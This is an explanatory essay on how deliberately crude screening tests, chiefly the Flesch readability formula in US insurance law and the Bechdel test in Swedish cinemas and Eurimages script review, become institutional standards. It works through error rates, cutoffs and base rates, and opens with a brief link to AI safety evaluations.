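# How deliberately crude screening tests become institutional standards, and what that means for AI evaluations

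## What is a deliberately crude screening test?

A screening test is a cheap test used on many cases to decide which ones deserve a closer look. It is deliberately crude if its makers simplified it knowing that it would miss much of what matters. Some of these tests are now part of ratings, funding, payment rules and law. Something similar may be happening in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers run quick safety checks on new models and some laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

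One example is the formula that the writing consultant Rudolf Flesch developed in the 1940s to rate how hard a text is to read from its average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. In *How to Write Plain English* (1979), Flesch conceded that it may look like "a very crude way of dealing with writing", but defended it by arguing that long words and long sentences give the reader's mind more work. The website Caslon quotes an earlier book in which he hoped for readers who "won't take the formula too seriously".

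The Bechdel test began in a 1985 comic strip by Alison Bechdel. A film passes if it has at least two named women who talk to each other about something besides a man. In her blog post *Testy*, Bechdel (2013) credits the idea to her friend Liz Wallace and recalls her relief when someone pointed out that the test is "a boiled down version" of a chapter by Virginia Woolf.

Clinics use the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire on which patients rate nine symptoms from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more usually prompts further assessment, so 10 is the cutoff, the score at which a result changes from pass to fail. Its developers expected a clinician to rule out bereavement, physical illness and a history of mania before diagnosing depression.

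All of these tests take little effort, and almost anyone can apply them. Each also relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Syllables stand in for a reader's effort, one conversation for the place of women in a story, and nine ratings for an illness. A crude measure can still be accurate. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, reports that Flesch's syllable count correlates at 0.95 with a count of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, which are much harder to count. Counting syllables instead therefore loses little. The formula loses more by leaving out features such as content and organisation, and DuBay notes that Flesch and other readability researchers wrote extensively about those omissions.

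### Screening and diagnosis

In medicine, a screening test is a rapid procedure that separates people who probably have a disease from people who probably do not. Wilson and Jungner took this definition from a 1951 American conference for *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968). Under this definition, the test is "not intended to be diagnostic", and anyone with a suspicious result must go on to a physician. *Screening programmes* (2020), a World Health Organization guide for policy-makers, describes screening as "a rough sorting process" and compares it to a sieve.

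A diagnostic test is meant to give a definite answer. A screening test is less certain, but it typically costs less, takes less time, and causes less danger and discomfort (Trevethan, 2017, *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*). Wilson and Jungner wanted tests simple enough for improvised field conditions. They also gave screening an openly economic aim, which was to let less highly trained staff do part of the work of doctors. They knew that simple, cheap tests can miss many cases. Testing urine for sugar, for example, misses large numbers of diabetics.

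The same test can prompt a closer look or settle the matter, depending on how people use it. *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, a paper about a method for finding out what equipment people use in online listening experiments, distinguishes a screening test, meaning the tasks themselves, from a screening strategy, meaning the way researchers embed and apply them. An institution can therefore change its strategy completely while keeping the same questions.

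Medical screening programmes involve much more than a test. In the seven steps of WHO's simplified pathway, staff identify who is eligible, invite them, test them, refer the people with positive results, diagnose them, treat them and report the outcomes. The reporting step exists partly to find cases that the test missed, so that the programme can improve. An organisation that borrows only the test can sort cases but lacks this way of correcting its errors.

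### An invented population of 1,000 cases

Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 cases, which could be texts, films, patients or AI models, and 100 of them are bad. The base rate is the share of tested cases that are bad, here 10%.

The inspector's test flags 80 of the 100 bad cases, so its sensitivity, the share of bad cases it flags, is 80%. It passes 810 of the 900 sound cases, so its specificity, the share of sound cases it passes, is 90%.

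| | Bad cases | Sound cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 20 bad cases that the test passes are false passes, which doctors call false negatives. The 90 sound cases that it flags are false alarms, or false positives. The test gets 890 of the 1,000 cases right, but only 80 of the 170 cases it flags, or 47%, are bad. A pass is more reliable, because only 20 of the 830 cases that pass, or 2.4%, are bad.

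The test is useful to an inspector who plans to look again, because closely examining the 170 flagged cases in the table, instead of all 1,000, finds 80 of the 100 bad ones. If the inspector relies on the test result alone, 90 sound cases are rejected and 20 bad ones are approved.

### Moving the cutoff

Many tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff for failing. A stricter cutoff catches more bad cases but also flags more sound ones. The middle row below shows the test just described, and the other rows show how it might perform with different cutoffs.

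| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | False passes | False alarms | Bad among flagged | Bad among passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 70% | 5 | 270 | 26% | 0.8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 20 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Lenient | 50% | 98% | 50 | 18 | 74% | 5.4% |

Wilson and Jungner used anaemia to illustrate the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In their example, 20 women in 100 are anaemic, and a blood test measures haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. If the test flags women below 10 grams per 100 millilitres, it finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 healthy women. Raising the cutoff to 12 grams finds 19 but wrongly flags 10, so four more anaemic women get treatment and eight more healthy women get a needless referral.

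A screening test that accepts too many false alarms in order to miss fewer cases stops being useful. *Understanding False Negative in Prenatal Testing* (2021) describes a prenatal screen whose usual cutoff, 2.5 times the median value, finds about 90% of affected pregnancies and raises false alarms in 5% of the others. A cutoff of about 0.6 times the median would find almost all affected pregnancies, but it would flag nearly 70% of everyone tested and so do little to narrow down who is likely to be affected.

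Statistics alone cannot determine the right setting, because the choice depends on how much harm each error does. According to WHO, people with a false pass may ignore real symptoms and be diagnosed late. False alarms lead to anxiety and to investigations that carry their own risks, and they can lengthen the wait for patients who are already ill. Some programmes use a very sensitive cutoff, then give everyone it flags a second, highly specific test. In the invented population, a strict first test would miss only 5 bad cases at that stage, but the approach works only if someone pays for 365 closer examinations.

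### When bad cases are rare

Now keep the middle cutoff and let the base rate fall to 1%, so that only 10 of the 1,000 cases are bad. The test flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 sound cases. Of 107 flags, 8 are right, which is 7.5%, down from 47%. The test itself has not changed at all. The general rule, with every quantity written as a fraction, is:

share of flagged cases that are bad = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

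When bad cases are rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. The figure for passes looks much better, since only 2 of the 893 passed cases are bad, or about 0.2%. But a test that passed everything would have been wrong only 1% of the time, so a good figure for passes may be due more to the rarity of bad cases than to the test.

WHO makes the same point about breast screening. With equal sensitivity and specificity, a positive mammogram is less likely to mean cancer in a country where the disease is less common. The base rate therefore matters whenever someone quotes a test's record from the study that introduced it. According to a published commentary on Trevethan's article, the base rate in such studies is often artificial, because it can depend on the budget and on which people with a known diagnosis were available. If researchers try the invented test on 500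 bad and 500 sound cases, 89% of its flags will be correct. For a population with a base rate of 1%, that figure is about twelve times the correct one.

### One-sided tests

The cutoff table also shows that a flag and a pass can differ greatly in how informative they are. At the lenient setting, a flag is strong evidence, since 74% of flagged cases are bad. A pass is weak evidence, because 5.4% of passed cases are bad, compared with 10% of all cases. At the strict setting, a pass is the more informative result, and a flag is little more than a reason to look again. People who use tests like these therefore need to know which result to trust at the cutoff they have chosen.

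Some tests are one-sided because of how they work, meaning that one result is more informative than the other wherever the cutoff lies. Sugar in the urine is a reason to investigate for diabetes, but the test misses so many diabetics that a negative result is only weak evidence that someone doesn't have the disease. The Bechdel test is also one-sided. A film can pass on one short conversation between two women about something other than a man, whatever the rest of the film is like. A fail shows that the film has no such conversation, but it still needs interpreting, because a film about a woman alone would also fail.

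### What counts as a bad case

All of these figures assume that somebody can find out which cases are really bad. Wilson and Jungner point out that filling in the four boxes of the table requires giving the whole population a definitive examination as well as the screening test. This is possible for anaemia but harder for blood pressure, because readings vary continuously with no gap between healthy and ill, and the borderline group may be far larger than the diseased one. If doctors define everyone above a certain reading as diseased, false alarms disappear, but only because of the definition. Wilson and Jungner thought the solution was to run randomised trials of treatment and set the cutoff where treatment starts to help.

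Even a correct flag may not benefit the person screened. WHO cites a British estimate that for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited to breast screening every three years, screening saves 4 from dying of breast cancer and leads to 13 being diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. The test correctly found cancer in all 17 women, and nobody can tell which of them it saved.

A crude test of readability or of the portrayal of women is harder to check than one for high blood pressure, because there is no fuller examination that everyone accepts as the truth and no equivalent of a treatment trial for a film. The cutoff then tends to become the definition. Flesch set the minimum score for "Plain English" at 60, and people can easily come to treat a text that scores 61 as plain whether or not its readers understand it.

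### Degrees of adoption

A crude test gradually becomes an institutional standard as organisations or laws start using its result to rate, fund, pay, permit or punish.

At the lowest degree of adoption, use is informal, so anyone may apply the test and nobody has to accept the result. The Bechdel test had this status for more than twenty years. It began as a comic strip, and Bechdel recounts that film students started discussing it online in the 2000s.

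In 2013 four Swedish art-house cinemas went further and published a rating, a seal of approval for films that pass the Bechdel test. Bechdel approved of the scheme and soon had to respond to accusations of censorship, which she considered absurd. Films without the seal could still reach an audience. But the seal advertises a pass, which is less informative than a fail.

A screening test can also be a condition of funding or payment, so that failing it costs somebody money. A film fund might refuse a grant to a film that fails, or an insurer might decline to cover treatment below a certain score. Employers do something similar when they make a health check a condition of the job. WHO finds a lack of evidence that such checks prevent health-related risks at work. The checks commonly include a blood pressure test, even though no standard criteria connect the reading to fitness for work, and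 an applicant can lose the job over the result.

The highest degree is a legal requirement, where a statute or regulation includes the test or a duty that a test score can satisfy. A person who fails cannot simply turn to a more lenient institution. DuBay traces laws requiring plain language in public and commercial documents to a 1960s movement, and notes that a series of articles attacking readability formulas followed.

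The error rates can stay the same at every degree while the consequences of an error become more serious. People can ignore the 90 false alarms in the invented population when the test is used informally, but if the law requires products to pass it, those false alarms could keep 90 sound products from being sold, unless the law also provides for the closer look.

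## How did a readability formula become insurance law?

In most American states, an insurer cannot sell certain kinds of policy unless the wording reaches a minimum score on Flesch's 1948 readability formula. Flesch held a law doctorate from Vienna and, according to Garner in *Plain talk*, became interested in reading comprehension while working at Columbia University's Reading Laboratory. He recommended the formula to people learning to write, as a yardstick for checking their progress, and remarked that quite a few people can write a booklet explaining an insurance policy without such help, "simply because they have the knack".

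### The two formulas

Flesch's *A new readability yardstick* (1948) introduced the Reading Ease score:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher Flesch score means an easier text. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that comics score 92 and the *Harvard Law Review* scores 32. Flesch fitted the formula's weights to the McCall–Crabbs lessons, a set of short passages with multiple-choice questions that American schools used to test children's reading. He measured a passage's difficulty by the school grade of the children who could answer 75% of its questions. The weights are therefore based on children reading school exercises and include no data on adults interpreting contracts.

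The second formula came from the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. Estimates put the average enlisted reader at ninth or tenth grade, while the older formulas put a sample of manual passages at about twelfth grade. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, refitted three existing formulas to this audience, Flesch's among them. They tested 531 enlisted trainees, most of them recent high-school graduates, and used 18 passages from Navy manuals on subjects that ranged from patching a pipe to saluting. Each trainee took a standard reading test and then received nine passages with every fifth word missing. A passage's grade level was the reading level at which half the trainees could restore at least 35% of the missing words. The refitted version of Flesch's formula is now known as the Flesch–Kincaid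 grade level:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here a higher number means a harder text. The formula's average grade for the 18 passages is 10.7, very close to the measured 10.9, but its grade for a single passage can be far off. The trainees' results put the passage on saluting at grade 5.8, while the formula put it at 9.3. For a passage on how rope is made, the results gave 16.1 and the formula gave 11.8. The formula made these errors of 3.5 and 4.3 grades on the same passages the researchers used to fit it, so it is unlikely to do better on a new text.

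Kincaid and colleagues also saw that writers could easily manipulate sentence length, one of the formula's two inputs. They noted that two other recent military formulas had left it out, and that this had advantages when people use a formula to rewrite a text, because splitting sentences is fairly simple and shortening words is much harder. They kept sentence length anyway because it improved the predictions. In one of the formulas they refitted, adding it raised the share of the variation in difficulty that the formula explained from 42% to 58%. Keeping it was reasonable for grading existing manuals, but is less obviously right for a rule that writers have to satisfy.

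### A worked example

Take an invented insurance clause with 30 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease score is

206.835 − (1.015 × 30) − (84.6 × 1.8) = 24.1

Now cut the clause into 14-word sentences and keep the same words:

206.835 − (1.015 × 14) − (84.6 × 1.8) = 40.3

The clause now scores 40.3, which meets the minimum of 40, the most common in state law. On the Navy's formula, the same cut lowers the clause from grade 17.4 to grade 11.1. Shuffling the words within each sentence into random order would not change the score of 40.3, because the counts would stay the same.

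Shortening sentences can also remove information the reader needs. Suppose a policy reads, "We will pay for the damage unless the pipe froze because you had turned off the heating." A drafter who wants shorter sentences might write, "The pipe froze. You had turned off the heating. We will not pay." The new version scores better, but without "unless" and "because", the reader can no longer tell that the insurer normally pays and that payment depends on why the pipe froze.

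### From drafting aid to statute

The armed forces were among the first institutions to make a formula binding. Kincaid and colleagues mention that the narrative parts of the technical orders for the C-5A, an Air Force transport plane, had to be no harder than tenth grade on another formula. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, the Navy researchers Duffy and U'Ren (1982) explain why such rules seemed necessary. Someone who buys an insurance policy or a radar set accepts whatever text comes with it, so the seller has little reason to spend money on clear writing. A regulator who wants to require clear writing needs an objective measure. A formula is cheap, whereas testing every document on readers costs too much and expert judges disagree about which texts are clear.

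State insurance regulators in the United States work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws that legislatures can adopt. Its model law on simplifying insurance policies requires a Reading Ease score of at least 40. This is a modest requirement, 20 points below the score that Flesch set for "Plain English" and only 8 points above his figure for the *Harvard Law Review*.

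Minnesota passed a Readability of Insurance Policies Act in 1977. According to the Laws of Minnesota (1977), policies should be "readable and understandable to a person of average intelligence, experience, and education". The act does not require or allow any change to the legal effect of a policy, so insurers could simplify the wording but not the structure of the cover. Maine followed in 1979 with a minimum readability score of 50, according to the Maine Revised Statutes' *Minimum policy language simplification standards* (2019). Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1979 report which found that two thirds of the states requiring clear writing in consumer regulations specified a formula score. Florida's rule applies to forms filed from October 1983, and Oklahoma's to forms issued from January 1992, according to the Oklahoma Statutes' *Requirement to be included in life, accident and health insurance policies*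 (2022).

The laws did lead insurers to rewrite their policies. IRMI's *plain language laws*, an entry in an insurance reference work, credits the state laws of the 1980s with prompting the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, to develop "easy to read policy forms". Policies still use much of that project's format and terminology.

### What the rules require now

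Most of these laws use the 1948 formula, and only a few use the Navy's version. NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state chart, shows a usual minimum score of 40. Connecticut, Florida, Michigan and New York require 45. Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts and North Carolina require 50 for at least some kinds of policy. Rhode Island uses the Flesch–Kincaid formula for health insurance, with a maximum of eighth-grade level. Nine states, including Illinois and Washington, have no readability provision.

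A low score can stop an insurer from selling a policy. The Massachusetts General Court's *Readability of policy form; definition; approval; actions based on language*, for example, requires an insurer to file a new form with the commissioner and bars the insurer from issuing it if the commissioner objects within thirty days that it fails to comply.

The details of each state's rule matter more than its minimum score. The table compares three states. The Texas entry uses the Texas Department of Insurance's *Adoption of Flesch Reading Ease Test* (1992), which the NAIC chart still lists. The Florida entry uses the Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2018), and the Colorado entry uses the NAIC chart.

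| | Texas | Florida | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | 40 | 45 | 50, or no harder than tenth grade |
| Main policies covered | Personal car, home, farm and title | Most policies, with exceptions such as large group policies | Health, car and some credit insurance |
| Left out of the count | Defined words, medical terms, legal terms of art, wording required by law | Defined words, medical terms, wording required by law or by a collective agreement | Cancellation notices, renewal notices and disclosure forms need no score |
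| Who vouches for the result | The insurer certifies in writing what it has left out | An officer of the insurer signs a certificate | The insurer files the score with the policy |
| Lower score allowed | No provision in the order | Yes, on three grounds | None listed in the chart |

Florida's regulator may accept a lower score if it would reflect the form's readability more accurately, if the nature of the policy warrants it, or if the difficult wording is there to comply with another law. Many other states give their commissioners a similar power.

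The exclusions can change a score a great deal. Imagined with ten defined terms of four syllables each, such as "deductible", in every 100 words, the invented clause that scored 24 would gain almost 24 points. In Texas and Florida the insurer leaves those ten words out, so the remaining 90 words average 1.56 syllables and the average sentence shrinks from 30 counted words to 27. The score becomes 47.8, which passes in both states, though the wording is the same. The regulators had a fair reason for the exclusion, since an insurer can't easily replace a medical or technical term. But the reader still has to cope with those words, and may need to look up the defined terms elsewhere in the policy.

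An insurer can also improve a policy's score by changing its punctuation, because both states count any group of words that ends in a full stop, semicolon or colon as a sentence. A 42-word sentence with semicolons after the fourteenth and twenty-eighth words counts as three 14-word sentences. Texas also lets the insurer use the shorter pronunciation when a dictionary gives two. That makes little difference to the score, but it shows how precisely a rule has to define counting when money depends on the result.

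Colorado's two limits, tenth grade on the Flesch–Kincaid formula and a score of 50 on Reading Ease, do not match. Relative to word length, Flesch–Kincaid gives sentence length almost three times the weight that Reading Ease does. If words average 1.8 syllables, a text reaches tenth grade when its sentences average about 11 words, but it scores 50 on Reading Ease only when they average four and a half words. The state's filing rule requires one figure or the other. If either is enough, an insurer whose policy has long words and short sentences will choose the grade level.

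The insurer does the counting in all three states. Florida's regulator may ask for more information to check a certificate, and a computer can check a syllable count in seconds, so a false score would be easy to catch. But the certificate doesn't help the regulator spot a correctly scored text that nobody can follow.

### Do readers understand a text better once it scores better?

In the most direct test, Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test according to common advice on clear writing. In one version they replaced 26% of the content words with more familiar ones. In another they broke up the sentences, which cut the average length from 21.3 words to 9.8. They made both changes in a third. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, the originals were at grade 11.5, the version with simpler words at 10.1, the version with shorter sentences at 7.3 and the combined version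 at 5.5.

Male Navy recruits, mostly aged 17 to 20, then read one version each. The researchers changed the task between experiments because each result might have been due to the kind of test.

| Experiment | Recruits | Task | Largest gain from simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | See the questions, read, then answer | Simpler words: from 60.0% to 63.3% correct |
| 2 | 571 | Answer against the clock with the text at hand | Simpler words, weakest readers: from 26.0% to 30.7% correct |
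| 3 | 124 | Fill in every fifth word | Both changes: 1.5 percentage points, not significant |
| 4 | 244 | Read, then answer from memory | Simpler words, weaker readers: a 13% increase |

Improving the text by six grades on the formula barely helped readers, except for weaker readers who had to remember what they had read. Their gain came from changing the words, which had changed the score least. Shortening the sentences changed the score much more but gave no reliable benefit in any of the experiments. Duffy and U'Ren also describe a 1962 experiment in which Coleman shortened sentences from a psychology textbook, much as in the worked example. The difference in comprehension between sentences averaging 38.6 words and sentences averaging 15.4 was only marginally significant.

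Duffy and U'Ren's fifth analysis shows why a formula can nevertheless look accurate. They returned to the data from the first and fourth experiments and found that, among the original passages, recruits did worse on those the formula rated as harder. The correlations between grade level and correct answers were −0.70 and −0.57. So the formula predicted fairly well which passages were difficult, although rewriting a passage to improve its score hardly made it easier. One explanation is that conscientious writers use short words and simple sentences, but also organise the material well and give examples. The formula measures only the first two habits, while readers benefit from all of them, so a drafter who is made to produce only short sentences may not help readers much.

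George Klare, a leading readability researcher of the time, defended the formulas but accepted that they only predict difficulty, and that shortening words and sentences to satisfy one may not help readers. He advised writers to look for familiar words and direct sentences first, then use the score as a check. He also thought that many experiments had found no effect because their readers were highly motivated, knew the subject or had plenty of time.

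It is a good defence of using formulas to sort existing texts, and Duffy and U'Ren's correlations support it, but it is a weaker defence of a legal minimum. Duffy and U'Ren followed Klare's advice and did not write to the formula. They chose unfamiliar topics, gave the recruits little reason to try hard and in one experiment put them under severe time pressure. All of this should have favoured the simpler versions, but the effect was still small.

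The experiments used only eight passages and a few hundred young men, which limits what they can show. In the second and third experiments, random assignment produced groups of unequal reading ability, and the researchers had to work around this in the analysis. They also allowed that a formula could be a useful criterion for extremely difficult texts, as long as the writer does not aim at the score. The insurance policies of the early 1970s may well have been that difficult, so the first round of rewriting could have helped more than these experiments suggest.

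Other research indicates that thoroughly rewriting a legal text does help. *Read but Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 1994 experiment by Masson and Waldron, in which students and clerical staff answered questions about extracts from a mortgage, a sale agreement, a bank loan and a lease. Even the best performers got only about half the questions right with the original wording, and about two thirds with a simplified version. The paper also describes recent work by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson on why contracts are hard to read, even for lawyers. The difficulty comes partly from rare jargon and partly from clauses inserted into the middle of other clauses. A syllable count will catch some of the jargon, but the formula treats an inserted clause as a few more words, however badly it interrupts the sentence.

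### Do policyholders understand their policies?

No study seems to have compared how well people understood their policies before and after a state adopted a minimum score. In medical terms, the states adopted a screening test but never set up the step that looks for missed cases. The legal scholar Michael Blasie counted 778 plain-language laws across the United States, covering far more than insurance. In an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Blasie on Plain Language Laws*, he writes that all but a handful "went untracked and unstudied" and that large questions remain about their effects.

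The nearest substitute is a 2026 experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues, which measures how well people can tell what current policies cover. The researchers described seven losses to 2,440 American homeowners and asked whether a typical home insurance policy would cover each one. Some homeowners answered from their general beliefs alone, while the others could also read the relevant extract from the most common standard policy in the country. That policy is a 2010 form from the Insurance Services Office, which had launched the simplification project decades earlier.

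Reading the policy made people more accurate in three of the seven cases, by 13 to 34 percentage points, and less accurate in three others, by roughly 18 to 33 points. It made no significant difference in the remaining case. Even where the policy helped, more than a quarter of readers gave the wrong answer. Readers were also more confident in their answers than people who had not seen the policy.

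One of the harmful extracts concerned a homeowner who noticed a switch giving off sparks and stopped using it, and the switch later caused a fire. The policy excludes losses that result from neglect, and many readers concluded that the insurer would not pay. But the policy defines neglect as a failure to protect the property "at and after the time of a loss", so the fire is covered. People who read the extract were 32 points less likely to get this right. "Neglect" is short and familiar, so it improves a readability score. Under a rule like those of Texas and Florida, the insurer would leave it out of the count because the policy defines it. Readers went wrong because they knew the word's ordinary meaning, and a syllable count could not have predicted that mistake.

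Schwarcz and colleagues think that many people read until they reached an answer and then stopped, or stopped paying attention. This is especially risky in insurance, where a policy often grants broad cover and then limits it a few lines later. They call this explanation speculative, but they have some evidence from their own experience. In a case about a collapsed deck, they first decided that the policy covered the loss, and changed their minds only after several AI models pointed to a later clause.

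The experiment can't show whether the laws failed, because nobody in it read a policy from before the laws, and the old wording may have been worse. It does show that decades of minimum scores have not produced policies that ordinary owners can reliably apply to their own homes. Florida's statute tells insurers to avoid "unnecessarily long, complicated, or obscure words", so a 2019 column in Insurance Journal was not quite fair when it complained that the statute covers formatting and scores but not vocabulary. But the statute sets no numerical test for that instruction, so an insurer can prove that a policy scores 45 but not that its words are no longer than necessary.

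The formula also doesn't measure length or order, because it uses only averages. *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy* (Bach, Cude and colleagues, 2025) examines two current home insurance policies. One from Ohio has 47,007 words, which would take an average adult more than three hours to read. The other, from California, is shorter but runs to 91 pages. It defines "dwelling" on page 16 and replaces the definition on page 82, with no page reference connecting the two. A statement that flood damage is excluded appears on the last page. Moving that statement to the first page would make it much easier to find but wouldn't change the Reading Ease score.

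## What happened when cinemas and film funders adopted the Bechdel test?

Institutions adopted the Bechdel test voluntarily, and it never acquired the legal force of the readability formula. Swedish cinemas used it to rate individual films, while the European film fund Eurimages used it to collect statistics about scripts, a purpose for which it is far better suited.

### From comic strip to common yardstick

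Alison Bechdel published "The Rule" in 1985 in her comic strip *Dykes to Watch Out For*. Two women are thinking of going to the cinema, and one says she only sees a film if it has at least two women in it, who talk to each other, about something besides a man. Her friend thinks the rule is strict but a good idea. No film qualifies, so they go home. Bechdel later described the strip as "a little lesbian joke in an alternative feminist newspaper".

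The rule spread slowly. Bechdel posted the strip on her blog in 2005, and by 2008 the novelist Charles Stross and the American radio network NPR were discussing it. The video series *Feminist Frequency* brought it to a larger audience in the 2010s, and film fans built an online database recording which films pass. People changed the rule too, with many versions requiring the women to have names and one requiring at least 60 seconds of conversation.

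Cineuropa's *It's a good film if two women are talking about something else* (2013) quotes Bechdel as saying she had "always felt ambivalent" about how the test became attached to her name. She also explained that she ignored interview requests about the Swedish rating because she ends up saying "simplistic things". In 2022, after a journalist used the test to criticise *Fire Island*, a romantic comedy about gay Asian men, Bechdel jokingly invented an extra rule that let the film pass.

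### The Swedish A rating

Four cinemas introduced the rating in 2013: Bio Rio in Stockholm, Roy in Gothenburg, Spegeln in Malmö and Röda Kvarn in Helsingborg. They printed an A, for "approved", on the posters and programmes of films that passed. Ellen Tejle, the director of Bio Rio, wanted to inform audiences and encourage distributors to offer more such films. According to PBS NewsHour's *Swedish Cinemas introduce rating system to test female presence in films* (2013), she pointed out that *Pulp Fiction*, *The Social Network* and every *Star Wars* film failed.

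The cinemas kept showing films without an A rating. DW's *Swedish cinemas stamp out sexism* (2013) reported that only about a third of the films at Bio Rio had passed by mid-December. The television channel Viasat Film said it would use the rating in its reviews, and Truthdig's *Sweden's New Film Rating System Zeroes In on Gender Bias* reports that the channel also scheduled a Sunday of films that pass.

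The state-owned Swedish Film Institute supported the rating. The institute helps fund almost every Swedish film, including all 23 released in 2012. Its director, Anna Serner, said the test would not become official policy for funding decisions, according to The Local's *Film critics divided on Swedish gender bias test*.

The campaign soon reported a large effect. Women and Hollywood's *What Happened After Swedish Theaters Introduced a Bechdel Rating for Its Movies?* (2016) puts the share of Swedish feature films passing the test at 30% in 2013, 60% in 2014 and 80% in 2015. By then 30 cinemas used the rating, and the seal had begun to appear on DVD covers.

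The rating probably caused little of the first jump. A feature film usually takes well over a year to write, finance and shoot, so most of the films released in 2014 must have had finished scripts before the first A appeared on a poster. Going from 30% to 60% also took only seven more passes, if Sweden released about 23 films a year. The rise to 80% came late enough for the rating to have helped, but the Film Institute had also launched a gender equality programme in 2013, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

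It is unclear whether any Swedish cinema still awards the A. The count of 30 cinemas dates from 2016, the year Tejle left Bio Rio, and no later count seems to exist.

### Eurimages and its script readers

Eurimages, the Council of Europe's fund for international film co-productions, began to examine gender in 2013. It had found that in 2012 it supported 37% of the projects written and directed by women and 50% of those by men, according to EWA Network's *Gender equality within Eurimages*. From 2014 it also asked the outside readers who assess scripts to apply the Bechdel test. Eurimages' *Reflection on "Gender"* presents this as a way to inform the fund's thinking about the content of projects. *MEDICI Fifth Workshop*, a record from the Swiss film-training foundation FOCAL, shows that the readers used a point system and asked the same questions about male characters.

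The results in Eurimages' *Gender Parity Statistics* (2020) cover eligible fiction scripts from 2014 to 2018:

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two named characters | 12% | 4% |
| Two named characters but no qualifying conversation | 42% | 18% |
| Pass | 46% | 78% |

The pass rate for women rose only to 51% when at least one of the producer, director and scriptwriter was a woman. The document calls the test a first step with "clear limitations", because portrayals on screen are hard to quantify. The document also states the rule inconsistently. One passage asks for two women in lead roles, while others ask only for two named women. Readers who followed the stricter wording would have failed more scripts.

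No Eurimages document appears to require a script to pass the Bechdel test to get funding. The fund ruled out gender quotas early on because it received few projects and had to fit in with the policies of 36 member states, according to FOCAL's *Reports Previous Workshops*. The current rules, in Eurimages' *Soutien à la coproduction*, took effect in January 2026. They list seven selection criteria, such as the quality of the script and the film's potential to find an audience, but the Bechdel test is not among them. A fail could still have influenced a decision informally, and the published pass rates can't rule this out because they combine funded and rejected scripts.

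The director's gender, by contrast, directly affects how much funding a project can receive. Eurimages can cover up to 17% of the production cost of a fiction or animation project, or up to 25% if a woman directs it, with a ceiling of €500,000 in both cases.

Eurimages has kept the test in a weaker form. Its *Short Guidelines for the Producer's Note of Intent* suggest that producers give their own opinion on how the test applies to their script. The fund updated the guidelines in December 2024 and still listed them in June 2026. The fund's *Gender Equality, Diversity and Inclusion Strategy (2025-2027)* (2024) describes the aim as raising awareness among producers and the experts who assess projects. An applicant's opinion is weaker evidence than an outside reader's, since the applicant wants the money. Eurimages seems to have published no pass rates for scripts after 2018, and the gender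 statistics in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) concern directors.

### One film and many films

The test is a poor guide to any single film. *The Room* (2003), regularly listed among the worst films ever made, passes because a mother and daughter discuss the mother's breast cancer. *Gravity* (2013) fails although its lead is a woman, because the only other main character is a man.

A test this unreliable can still reveal a pattern across many films. Suppose it fails 70% of the films that sideline women and passes 70% of those that don't, so that its sensitivity and specificity are both 70%. If half of all films sideline women, three in ten of the films that fail will be sound, which is a bad basis for judging any of them. Now suppose that the share of films that sideline women falls from 60% in one decade to 40% in the next. The share that fails will fall too:

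- Earlier decade: (0.6 × 70%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 54%
- Later decade: (0.4 × 70%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 46%

With 1,200 films from each decade, chance would very rarely produce an eight-point drop, so a researcher could be confident that something had changed, though the drop understates the real improvement of 20 points. With only 23 films from each decade, the same drop would be almost no evidence of change.

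This only works if the error rates stay the same. If writers begin adding a short conversation to earn an A, fewer films will fail even though the number that sideline women hasn't changed. That is another reason to be careful with the Swedish figures. Eurimages' readers had less effect on what they were measuring, because producers got no seal or money for passing.

Of Eurimages' scripts, 78% passed the male version of the test and 46% passed the female version. Small casts alone cannot easily explain this gap, because a film with a tiny cast may well fail both versions. The gap is wider among popular films. The psychologists Appel and Gnambs (2022) found that 49.6% of the 1,200 most popular films of the previous 40 years passed the Bechdel test, while 95% of a smaller set of 341 passed the male version. Films became more likely to pass the Bechdel test over the period, and expensive films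 were less likely to pass it than cheap ones.

As of 2026, the fans' database covers more than 10,000 films, and 57% of them pass. Another 10% have two women who talk to each other only about men, 22% have two women who never talk to each other, and 11% don't have two women at all. Users choose which films to add, so the sample isn't random, but its pass rate is reasonably close to Appel and Gnambs's figure. In 2013, Serner claimed that 90% of the films shown in Sweden the year before had failed, which is much harder to reconcile with either figure. She may have been using a stricter version of the rule.

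Researchers have also tried to automate the test, which forces them to decide what the rule means. Faith Lawrence found in 2011 that the results depend on how strictly they apply it. The rule does not specify where a conversation begins or ends, or whether a conversation counts if two women discussing their work mention a male colleague. In *Key Female Characters in Film Have More to Talk About Besides Men* (2015), Agarwal and colleagues used software to apply the test to screenplays, and found that women were less central to the story in films that failed. This is good evidence that the test captures something real on average, although there can be many exceptions, such as *Gravity*.

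### The Swedish dispute over numbers and quality

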